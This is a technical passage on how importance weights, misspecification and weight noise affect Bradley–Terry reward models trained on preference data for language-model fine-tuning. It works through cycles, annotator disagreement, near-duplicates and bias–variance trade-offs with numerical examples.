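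Let f_test be the function in the space that comes closest to the true average outcome over the test distribution, and f_v the closest one over the distribution that the weight v implies. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that, for a penalty that shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, the error of the fit satisfies with high probability

‖f̂ − f_test‖ ≤ C √G · n^(−u/(2u + s(1 − t) + t)) + ‖f_v − f_test‖,

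where the norms are root-mean-square differences over the test distribution. The exponent combines three properties of the problem. The smoothness of f_v is u, from ½ to 1. The capacity of the function space is s, from 0 for finitely many parameters to 1. The heaviness of the weights' tail is t, which is 0 when the weights have an upper limit and can rise to 1 when they don't. C gathers the constants. G measures how far the weights neglect parts of the test distribution. When the ratio of correct to used weights is bounded, its maximum can serve as G.

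More data shrinks the term with n but not the last term, which is the distance between f_test, the best function for the intended distribution, and f_v, the best function for the distribution that the weights describe. For squared loss on the labels of the two-type example, f_test is 0.65 and f_v is 0.70 when instruction prompts get double weight, so the permanent error is 0.05. G is 1.5 in this case, which multiplies the shrinking term by about 1.2. If the function space contains the true function, f_v and f_test are equal and the last term is zero, which recovers the invariance result for any weight that meets the moment conditions.

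With exactly correct weights the last term also vanishes, and the exponent shows how much heavy weights slow convergence. In a finite-dimensional problem with u = ½, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the weights are bounded and like n^(−1/4) if t = 1. A hundred times as much data then cuts the bound by a factor of about 3 when t = 1, instead of 10 with bounded weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues also analyse clipping, which introduces a deliberate weight error. If the clipping threshold rises with n at the right rate, this error disappears as the data grow, and the clipped fit still converges to f_test at a rate arbitrarily close to the one for bounded weights.

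The theorem assumes that f_test exists in the function space with a finite norm, which narrows the nonparametric, misspecified case. A Gaussian kernel's functions can approximate any target arbitrarily closely, so under this assumption the space must contain the truth, and the permanent error cannot arise. The error can arise for linear and polynomial kernels, a fixed number of random features, neural tangent kernels of finite width, and additive kernels, which build a function as a sum of parts.

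Their simulations suggest that weights can also matter for a Gaussian kernel when data are limited. They drew training inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 and test inputs from one centred on 1.5, then compared weighted and unweighted fits over a range of penalties. When the true function was smooth, the unweighted fit was slightly better at its best penalty. When the true function was close to a step function, which Gaussian kernels approximate badly, weighting helped. A likely reason is that the penalty kept the fit away from step-like functions, so the flexible model behaved like a restricted one. The theorem's permanent term doesn't explain the benefit, because the kernel could approximate the step with enough data and a small enough penalty. With a polynomial kernel of degree 1, which fits a straight line, weighting clearly helped.

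The theorems concern squared loss. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend them to classification by taking the sign of the regression function, so their bounds don't apply directly to the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The structural point still applies, because the Bradley–Terry reward difference is itself an additive structure. The model can only fit preferences of this form, however large the reward network is.

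## Why a large reward network can still be misspecified

A Bradley–Terry reward model can be misspecified even when its network is large enough to approximate any reward function, because differences between rewards cannot represent every pattern of preferences. One hundred responses to a prompt form 4,950 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but their rewards have only 99 independent differences. Extra parameters help the network learn those differences but do not increase their number.

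*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a reward model can be misspecified. The network may be too limited to represent the true reward, or the preferences may not depend on a reward difference at all. A larger network helps only with the first problem.

For preferences to fit a Bradley–Terry model, their odds have to multiply. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 7 to 3, and B to C at the same odds, the model requires them to prefer A to C at odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. If they actually prefer A to C with probability 0.75, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the preferences consistently rank A best and C worst.

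Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly when they could have come from a process that draws the chosen and rejected responses independently, given the prompt. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one. In a simulation with 16 items, they compared Bradley–Terry preferences with altered preferences that had the same best-fitting rewards. After 131,072 comparisons, both fits were close to those rewards, but the average error in the preference probabilities was 0.028 for the original preferences and 0.066 for the altered ones. The altered preferences had a larger error because they don't follow a Bradley–Terry model, and more data cannot correct that.

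### The best reward depends on which pairs are in the data

When no reward function fits the preferences, the best compromise changes with the sampling distribution. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved this for unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response, so network capacity plays no part. Take a single prompt, and let a policy π generate both responses in every pair. Raising the reward of a response z changes the expected log-likelihood at a rate proportional to

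π(z) · [true win rate of z against π − fitted win rate of z against π],

where the win rate against π is the probability that z beats a response drawn from π. At the best fit this rate is zero. Every response that π can generate therefore has the correct fitted win rate, even if the individual probabilities that make it up are wrong.

Now suppose the fit gets some pair wrong, so that its probability of y beating y′ differs from the true one. Let π′ be a policy that generates y′ half of the time and otherwise draws from π. The win rate of y against π′ is

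½ (win rate of y against π) + ½ (probability that y beats y′).

The old fit has the correct win rate against π but the wrong probability against y′, so its win rate against π′ is wrong. The best fit for π′ has to get that win rate right, so it cannot be the old fit. At least one reward difference involving y must have changed. (The theorem as stated names the difference between y and y′, but the proof shows only that some difference changes.)

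Because π and π′ can generate the same responses, positive importance weights can make data from one match the distribution of data from the other. The theorem is therefore the converse of the invariance result for well-specified models. If preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry model, some positive weights that do not depend on the label change the fitted reward.

Munos and colleagues recommend replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one beats the other. A flexible preference model can fit the preference probability for each pair separately, so the sampling distribution has essentially no effect on what it learns from unlimited data.

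### A cycle of three responses

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. A cycle like this can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people each rank three responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3.

With equal weights, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If the A–B comparison has double weight, the best reward for A satisfies

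2(0.7 − σ(r_A − r_B)) + (0.3 − σ(r_A − r_C)) = 0.

By symmetry, C stays at 0 and B's reward is the negative of A's. If t is A's reward, the equation becomes 2σ(2t) + σ(t) = 1.7, which gives t ≈ 0.16. Doubling a different comparison changes which of the three has the highest reward.

| Comparison with double weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
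| B–C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| C–A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so only the weights change the ranking. These weights can arise from a policy that generates A and B 40 per cent of the time each and C 20 per cent, since it produces A–B pairs twice as often as either of the other pairs. Against that policy, A's true win rate is 54 per cent, C's is 50 and B's is 46. If the training pairs came from a policy that generated all three equally often, fitting with correct importance weights would rank A first, but a weight error that cancelled them would leave all three tied.

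The weights can reorder responses only under some departures from Bradley–Terry. The fitted rewards rank responses by their true win rates against the policy, so the weights cannot change the order if, whenever annotators prefer A to B, A also does at least as well as B against every other response. This condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity: if annotators prefer A to B and B to C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.75, satisfies it. Equal weights give A, B and C rewards of 0.66, 0 and −0.66, and doubling the weight of A–C gives 0.62, 0 and −0.62. In the cycle, A beats B but does much worse than B against C, so their order depends on how often C appears.

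This protection holds only if each pair's weight is a product of one factor per response, as it is with policy ratios. Errors in a response's log-probability and flattening both preserve that form, but clipping the weight of the whole pair does not.

### Annotators who disagree

Annotator disagreement is a common reason that preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They proved that when every pair is equally common, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others, or equivalently its win rate against a uniform policy. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities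 of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that this result determines only the order of the rewards, not their values.

One of their simulations shows how an improving policy can reverse a ranking. Each alternative has a number from 0 to 1. All annotators value an alternative below 0.8 at its number, but above 0.8, half value it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Against a policy that generates the whole range evenly, an uncontroversial response at 0.6 wins 70 per cent of the time and a divisive one at 0.9 wins 50 per cent. Against a better policy that generates only the range from 0.5 to 1, the uncontroversial response wins 40 per cent of the time and the divisive one still wins 50 per cent. The divisive response now gets the higher reward, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

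Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value, then under mild conditions the fitted order matches the order of average values. Preferences with this kind of noise also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so policy weights cannot reorder the responses.

Weights that depend on the hidden context cause more harm because they change the preference probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes and prefer other content, and the remaining low-income users prefer the grant information, the grant information wins 20 per cent of comparisons. Doubling the weight of low-income users raises the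 figure to 33 per cent, and even a preference model would learn the new figure. The same thing can happen when a developer combines data sets from different annotators and gives each set its own weight. Modelling the groups explicitly is difficult with pairs alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

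### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often generate many versions of the same answer. If an exact copy of B is added to the three-response cycle and all four responses are compared equally often, A gets a reward of 0.20, both copies of B get 0 and C gets −0.20. A's reward rises because A usually beats B and is now compared with B twice as often as with C. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and data were unlimited, adding the copy would make no difference.

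Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust to near-duplicate responses. They propose weighting each pair of responses a and b by w(a)w(b), where w(a) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data. Suppose three responses sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1,1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the near-duplicate 0.395, while the other two weights each fall by less than 0.04. If annotators' rewards vary smoothly across this space, the weighted fit hardly changes.

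Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after near-duplicates were added. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward on both data sets. They built the example to show the problem and make no claim about how common near-duplicates are in practice. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies near-duplicates as the harder case, since they can also change the total probability that the trained policy assigns to an answer.

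Clone-robust weights have the same product form as policy ratios but a different target. They approximate a target that covers the response space evenly, whereas policy ratios reproduce the new policy's distribution. If the new policy generates twenty paraphrases of one answer, all twenty count under policy ratios, but they count roughly as one under clone-robust weights. With misspecified preferences, the two methods can rank responses differently, and the developer has to choose a target before calling either set of weights wrong.

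### Pairs selected from several candidates

Developers often build a preference pair by sampling N responses, asking a judge for the best one and pairing it with another response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the reward that a model learns from such pairs. If the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the policy, the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The best-fitting reward is the log of a response's probability under best-of-N sampling minus the log of its probability under the policy. When each individual response is improbable, this is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the policy's responses that the judge ranks below it. The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is then 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. The reward ranks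 responses correctly, but its scale depends on N, and each response's percentile depends on the policy.

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates, either chosen at random or as the worst of them. If the judge is consistent, the better response wins every comparison, and no finite rewards can give a probability of 1 under Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for reward functions with a limited range, the best fit approaches the independent version as N grows. The average squared difference in margins falls at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst, so Bradley–Terry is a better approximation when N is large.

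Selection also introduces an error into the usual importance weights. When the rejected response is a random candidate, the other N − 2 candidates must also be worse than the chosen one. A pair whose better response has percentile rank F (as a fraction) therefore appears with a frequency proportional to π_old(a) π_old(b) F^(N − 2), but the policy ratio omits F^(N − 2). If N = 4 and the target is ordinary pairs from the new policy, pairs whose better response is at the 90th percentile are overweighted by a factor of (0.9/0.5)², or about 3.2, relative to pairs whose better response is at the median.

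### Reward models smaller than the judge

Limited capacity still matters for reward models in practice. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model is usually much smaller than the language model it helps to train. If a larger model supplies the labels, the reward model has to imitate a judge that can represent finer distinctions and reads both responses together. More parameters would help the reward model represent those distinctions, but it would still score each response alone.

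Ye and colleagues use a larger auxiliary preference model to help train the small one. The auxiliary model predicts labels for new responses from the reference policy, which generated the training pairs. These predictions reduce the variance of the small model's estimated parameters when that model is misspecified. If the reference policy's probabilities are correct, the terms added using these predictions average to zero, so the small model still converges to the best fit for that policy's responses. It still needs importance weights to fit another policy's responses. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a policy-training algorithm that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

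### How far preference data depart from Bradley–Terry

The most direct measurements come from language models acting as judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit (a task from the Moral Machine experiment). Chawla and colleagues then tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the same violations that let policy weights reorder responses. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single score plus independent noise could not explain the violations. They remained significant when prompt wording and presentation order were held fixed.

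Statistically significant violations can still be small. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of cities, 5.7 per cent of triplets violated the condition, rising to 13.8 per cent for triplets that included Denver. To test whether such violations affect prediction, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models and tested it on held-out pairs. Its improvement over a single Bradley–Terry model was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. The improvement was small or absent for city populations and jokes, even though the mixture fitted to the joke judgements had more than one component for five of the seven language models. Gemma 4 31B's judgements needed only one component in three of the four tasks.

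They also fitted the mixture to existing human answers to the moral dilemmas. One component, with 59 per cent of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, ranked doctors and executives above them, and the remaining 15 per cent resembled neither. This is a clear case of hidden context, but people choosing whom a car should hit may disagree more than people comparing answers to a programming question. The method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated between items.

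For chatbot responses, the evidence is less direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They fitted models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, and estimated how much of the variation in reward the text explained. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two data sets combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the levels are uncertain, but the combined data again had the lowest share.

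Ordinary reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently depending on which of the two sets they used. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. Giving one set more weight would presumably move the combined model towards one of these extremes. However, those weights would depend on the labelling instructions, so the comparison does not measure the effect of errors in policy ratios.

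Existing data make it hard to test directly whether human comparisons of chatbot responses fit a Bradley–Terry model. Detecting a cycle requires repeated comparisons of at least three responses to the same prompt, and most responses appear in only one pair. Pukdee and colleagues' independence condition could be tested instead, but they acknowledge that this may be difficult for data as complex as text.

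### When the misfit is too small to matter

A wrong model of human choice can still produce a useful reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a theoretical analysis of learning rewards from human behaviour. In that analysis, the Boltzmann model, the general form of Bradley–Terry for choices, was robust to a range of specific errors, while a model that assumed people always choose optimally was not robust to any.

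When preferences depart only slightly from the Bradley–Terry model, the weights also have little effect on the fitted rewards. If each step of the three-response cycle has a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.7, doubling the A–B weight gives A and B rewards of only 0.04 and −0.04. The model then predicts that A beats B 52 per cent of the time. This error would be hard to notice beside ordinary sampling error, though an optimiser that always picks the highest reward would still choose A.

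The misfit may also lie in comparisons that the new policy rarely generates, which contribute little to the first-order shift from the previous section. In the stronger cycle, suppose the new policy generates A and B equally often and C less than 1 per cent of the time. The correct weight on A–B is then 55 times the weight on each of the other comparisons, and the fitted difference between A and B is 0.82, close to the 0.85 that would match their true preference probability. Doubling or halving the A–B weight changes that difference by less than 0.03. Omitting the weights would still be a serious mistake, because the fit would then give A and B the same reward.

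## What noisy weights cost with finite data

Noise in the weights that averages out for every pair doesn't bias the fitted reward, but with finite data it makes the reward less precise. Exact weights also reduce precision, because any uneven weighting makes the fit depend heavily on a few pairs. A developer therefore has to balance the bias from omitting the weights against the variance from using them.

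### The variance of a weighted fit

Let v be the weight that a pair actually gets, whether or not it is correct, and let ℓ be the pair's loss. Shimodaira showed that in large samples the weighted estimate is approximately normal around the best-fitting parameter, with variance

(1/n) H⁻¹ G H⁻¹, where H = E[v ∇²ℓ] and G = E[v² ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ].

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because G is between two copies of H⁻¹. G measures how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next, and H measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the loss is flat there, a small chance error in the gradient moves the parameters a long way.

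For a Bradley–Terry model whose weights ignore the label, averaging over labels gives

G = E[v² (p(1 − p) + m²) ∇d ∇dᵀ].

The term p(1 − p) measures the randomness of the label, and m² is the squared misfit. Doubling every weight quadruples G and halves each H⁻¹, so the variance stays the same. More uneven weights usually raise the variance, because G contains squared weights and the large ones dominate it.

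If the weights are unrelated to everything else about the pairs, the variance is E[v²]/E[v]² times that of an unweighted fit. The same factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ v)² / Σ v².

Suppose 900 pairs have weight 1 and 100 pairs have weight 9. The weights sum to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so the effective sample size is 360. The fit is about as precise as one based on 360 equally weighted pairs.

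### The cost of unbiased noise

Suppose the logarithm of each weight has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The weight used is then w · exp(sZ), where Z is a standard normal variable. The average of exp(sZ) is exp(s²/2), and the average of its square is exp(2s²). The noise therefore multiplies H by exp(s²/2) and G by exp(2s²), and it multiplies the variance by

exp(2s²) / exp(s²/2)² = exp(s²).

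This factor is 1.28 for s = 0.5, 2.7 for s = 1 and 55 for s = 2. If the correct weights are all equal, noise of these sizes reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 pairs to 7,800, 3,700 and 180 respectively.

Noisy weights increase the standard error even when the model is well-specified. For example, if a reward model's only parameter is a bonus for bulleted lists, and annotators prefer the response with the list with probability 0.65 on every prompt, the model is well-specified and the true bonus is 0.62. With 10,000 equally weighted pairs, the standard error of the estimated bonus is 0.021. Weight noise of s = 2 raises it to 0.155, a quarter of the bonus.

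Independent errors of 0.02 nats per token give s = 0.28 for a pair with 200 tokens, which raises the variance by only 8 per cent. For a pair with 10,000 tokens, the same error per token gives s = 2. Token probabilities that are accurate enough for short summaries may therefore be too noisy for long chains of reasoning.

Exact weights also reduce the effective sample size. If log w is roughly normal across the source pairs with standard deviation τ, exact weights multiply the variance by about exp(τ²), and independent noise raises this to exp(τ² + s²). With τ = 1.5 and s = 1, 10,000 pairs give an effective sample size of about 390. The effective sample size depends only on the total spread of the weights, so you can't tell from a low value whether the policies really differ or the weights are noisy.

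### Why unweighted fits are best under correct specification

If the model is well-specified, importance weights have no bias to remove, so they add variance without any benefit. Shimodaira had shown that in this case uniform weights are the best weights in large samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to finite samples above a certain size. It also compared unweighted maximum likelihood with every possible estimator, including ones that don't use weights.

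The result depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much a typical observation reveals about the parameters. For a Bradley–Terry model it is

I = E[q(1 − q) ∇d ∇dᵀ],

evaluated at the true parameters. Averaging over source pairs gives I_S, and averaging over target pairs gives I_T. A pair is informative if its outcome is uncertain and its two responses differ in ways that the parameters affect. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 when one response wins 95 per cent of the time.

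Ge and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the unweighted fit on the target distribution is, with high probability, at most a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all true parameters in a neighbourhood. The trace compares, for each direction in parameter space, how much the target predictions depend on it with how much the source data reveal about it. When source and target are the same, the trace equals the number of parameters.

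Suppose a reward model has separate bonuses for lists and headings, and each pair differs in only one of them. Lists are the difference in 90 per cent of source pairs but only half of target pairs, and all outcomes are equally uncertain. The trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, compared with 2 when there is no shift, so reaching the same accuracy takes 2.8 times as many pairs. Weighting cannot make up for the shortage of source pairs that differ in headings.

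For a weighted fit, the corresponding quantity is Tr(G H⁻¹), which is never smaller than Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) if the weights are exact and the model is well-specified. The two are equal in the lists-and-headings example because each bonus has its own pairs and the weights are uniform within each group. They differ when groups share a parameter. Suppose the single list bonus with probability 0.65 applies to two equally common types of prompt, and the target mixes them 80:20. The exact weights are then 1.6 and 0.4, and their mean square is 1.36, so weighting increases the variance by 36 per cent for no benefit.

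Ge and colleagues' proofs for the unweighted fit don't require a bounded density ratio, which matters for language models because their ratios can be enormous. The proofs do require a unique minimum and, for the lower bound, an invertible information matrix. A reward network with more parameters than training pairs generally meets neither condition. In their logistic regression example, the guarantee requires a number of observations proportional to d⁴, where d is the number of parameters, even without a shift. For a linear reward on 4,096 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁴ pairs, though they acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight.

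They also argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. This argument is weaker for reward models, because a larger network cannot correct the misspecification when preferences don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. For misspecified models, they show that exact weighting is minimax optimal in some specially constructed cases. The theorem therefore shows that weighting can be the best method, but not that it usually is.

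### How many pairs noisy weights need

We can compare bias and variance directly using the earlier example, in which the model fits one list bonus to both instruction prompts (true probability 0.8) and casual prompts (0.5). The two types are still equally common in the source, but instruction prompts now make up 80 per cent of the target.

The best single probability for the target is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. An unweighted fit converges to 0.65, so its bias is 0.09 and its squared bias is 0.0081. Its variance is 0.65 × 0.35 / n = 0.2275/n.

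Exact weights are 1.6 for instruction prompts and 0.4 for casual ones, and they remove the bias. In this model the fitted probability is a weighted average of the labels, so n times its variance is

½ × 1.6² × (0.16 + 0.06²) + ½ × 0.4² × (0.25 + 0.24²) = 0.234.

In each bracket, the first number is the variance of the label and the second is the squared misfit. The weighted fit has a lower mean squared error once 0.234/n is less than 0.0081 + 0.2275/n, which holds from the first pair. (The effective sample size alone would have suggested a variance of 0.262/n. The sandwich formula gives a lower figure because the heavily weighted pairs have more predictable labels.)

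Noise multiplies 0.234 by exp(s²) and leaves the bias at zero. For s = 2 the variance is 12.78/n, and the break-even point is

n = (12.78 − 0.2275) / 0.0081 ≈ 1,550.

| Noise s | Variance multiplier | n × variance | Pairs needed to beat the unweighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.234 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.300 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.636 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 2.22 | 246 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 12.8 | 1,549 |

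The last row probably overstates the break-even sample size, because it uses a large-sample formula. With s = 2, the average squared noise comes mostly from draws about four standard deviations above the mean. Draws that large occur about once in 30,000 pairs, so a sample of 1,550 usually has none, and its fit varies less than the formula predicts. The true break-even is probably closer to 1,000 pairs.

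Both figures are small for a preference data set, but the bias in this example is large. The break-even number is inversely proportional to the squared bias. If omitting the weights shifted the probability by 0.01 and the variances stayed the same, the weighted fit would need about 4,100 pairs to beat the unweighted fit with weight noise of s = 1, and about 125,000 with s = 2.

### Flattening as a compromise

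Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). This also multiplies the error in the weight's logarithm by η, so the noise multiplier falls from exp(s²) to exp(η²s²), or from 55 to 2.7 with s = 2 and η = 0.5. In the example, the same η reduces the ratio between the two exact weights from 4 to 2, so the fit converges to 0.70 and a bias of 0.04 returns.

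The table shows the root-mean-square error of the fitted probability with s = 2, using the same large-sample formula.

| η | Bias | Error with 1,000 pairs | Error with 10,000 pairs | Error with 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
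| 1 (full weights) | 0 | 0.113 | 0.036 | 0.011 |

Of these values, the best η is 0.5 with 1,000 pairs, 0.75 with 10,000 and 1 with 100,000. With 1,000 pairs, the fit with moderately flattened weights has about half the error of the unweighted fit, but the fully weighted fit has more error than either.

Nobody knows the bias in advance, so η has to be chosen by validation. Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which weights the loss on held-out examples by the density ratio. With exact weights, this gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, but they cite experiments in which such estimates were consistently too low. Noisy weights also make the validation score noisy, so neighbouring values of η may be hard to tell apart. Validating on a small set of labelled pairs from the new policy would avoid the problem.

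### When estimated ratios beat exact ones

The calculations so far assume that the noise is independent of the data. That assumption fails when the ratio is estimated on the same pairs, and the resulting errors can make the fit more precise than exact weights would.

Suppose a sample of 100 source pairs contains 57 instruction prompts instead of the expected 50. The exact weights, 1.6 and 0.4, then give instruction prompts 84 per cent of the total weight, although their share of the target is 80 per cent. Weights based on the observed shares, 0.8/0.57 and 0.2/0.43, give them exactly 80 per cent. These weights misestimate the population ratio, but their errors cancel the chance imbalance in the sample.

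Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, begin with a similar case. They estimate the average of an outcome Y that is observed for only half of the units, chosen at random, with a single binary covariate X. Weighting by the proportion of units observed in each covariate group achieves the lowest possible variance. Using the true probability of one half instead adds the average of E[Y | X]² to that variance.

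In a weighted Bradley–Terry fit, the gradient takes the place of the outcome, and its average for a given pair is proportional to the misfit. Estimating the ratio therefore helps only if the model is misspecified. In the two-type example, using estimated source shares reduces n times the variance from 0.234 to 0.225, and this reduction is exactly the contribution of the squared misfits.

The result also applies to other weighted estimators. *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler* (Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi, 2007) shows that when the sampling distribution belongs to a parametric family, estimating it by maximum likelihood gives a lower asymptotic variance than using the true distribution. Wooldridge's *Inverse probability weighted M-estimators for sample selection, attrition, and stratification* shows the same for estimated selection probabilities in a broad class of weighted fits,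 whether or not the outcome model is correct. Wooldridge later extended the result to more general patterns of missing data.

For reward models, there are three main obstacles to using it:

- The ratio must come from the same source pairs as the fit. If a developer estimates the source shares on a separate sample of equal size, the second sample's chance imbalance adds to the first, and n times the variance rises to 0.243.
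- The target shares must be known or estimated from a large sample. Estimating them from m unlabelled target pairs adds 0.0144/m to the variance. In this example, m has to be about 1.6 times n before fully estimated ratios beat exact ones. Hirano and colleagues find a similar ambiguity for the average effect on people who received a treatment, where using the true probabilities throughout may be better or worse than estimating them throughout.
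- The estimated ratio must be able to converge to the true one. The conditions in Hirano and colleagues include selection probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1 and have at least seven derivatives for each covariate. A classifier that compares long texts is unlikely to be in that regime, and one that misses real differences between the policies adds bias that none of these theorems cover.

A more realistic use is to adjust exact weights on a few coarse features. Hirano and colleagues suggest using the true probability, when it is available, as the leading term of the estimate and adding flexible terms to it. For preference pairs, a developer could start with policy ratios and rescale them so that the weighted share of each topic and length band matches its share in a large sample from the new policy.

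### What the debiased estimator protects against

The debiased estimator of Kato and colleagues uses weighted source data to correct a separate model's predictions for target inputs. Error in the ratio affects the estimate only through its product with the error in those predictions. For the estimate to converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, both errors must shrink to zero and their product must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Two errors of order n^(−0.3) meet this condition, although either alone would shrink too slowly. For example, with 10,000 pairs, a ratio error of 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.05 have a product of 0.005, which is half of 1/√n (0.01).

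The method splits the data because flexible estimators partly fit the noise in their training set. If the same labels trained the predictor and then corrected it, the correction would be too small.

In the two-type example, suppose the weights on instruction prompts are 10 per cent too high. A plain weighted fit converges to 0.744 instead of 0.740. If the predictor gives 0.78 and 0.52 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.5, debiasing with weights rescaled to average 1 removes most of this error, giving an estimate of 0.7406.

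The method helps much less with variance. The correction still multiplies each label by its weight, so uneven weights amplify the randomness of the labels. With noise of s = 2, even a perfect predictor reduces the variance (multiplied by n) only from 12.8 to 12.3, before counting any error from a finite target sample. Developers with very noisy weights would still have to flatten or clip them, but with a good predictor this would introduce little bias.

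Kato and colleagues also propose a self-debiased version, which uses an unweighted fit of the restricted model as the predictor when no flexible one is available. They state that it converges at the n^(−1/2) rate as long as the ratio estimate converges at all. This claim looks too strong for misspecified models, because the predictor's error is then the unweighted model's misfit, which doesn't shrink with more data. In the example above, the self-debiased estimate is 0.744, the same as the plain weighted fit.

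Kato and colleagues simulated the full method with 1,000 training and 500 test observations. In one simulation, the true outcome was a quadratic function of two covariates, with noise of variance 1. When they fitted a linear model, the mean squared error on the test distribution was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with estimated weights and 3.1 with the debiased method. With the correct quadratic model, the errors were 1.01, 1.02 and 1.08 in the same order, so the debiased method was slightly worse. With a binary outcome, which is closer to a preference label, and a correct logistic model, the errors were 0.154, 0.156 and 0.198. They attribute the deterioration to splitting the data.

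In the quadratic simulation, a flexible kernel regression used alone had an error of 1.03, far below any of the linear fits. Someone who only wants predictions would do better to use the flexible model. For preference data, the equivalent is a preference model, which doesn't give each response a reward. The debiased method would still be useful for turning that model's predictions into a scalar reward fitted to the new policy's responses.

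## Why weights lose their effect in networks that separate the training data

The bias and variance calculations so far assume that the loss has a minimum at finite parameters. If a network gives every training pair a positive margin, the loss has no such minimum, because the network can always lower it by increasing all the margins. As the margins grow, the importance weights and any errors in them have less and less influence on how the network ranks responses.

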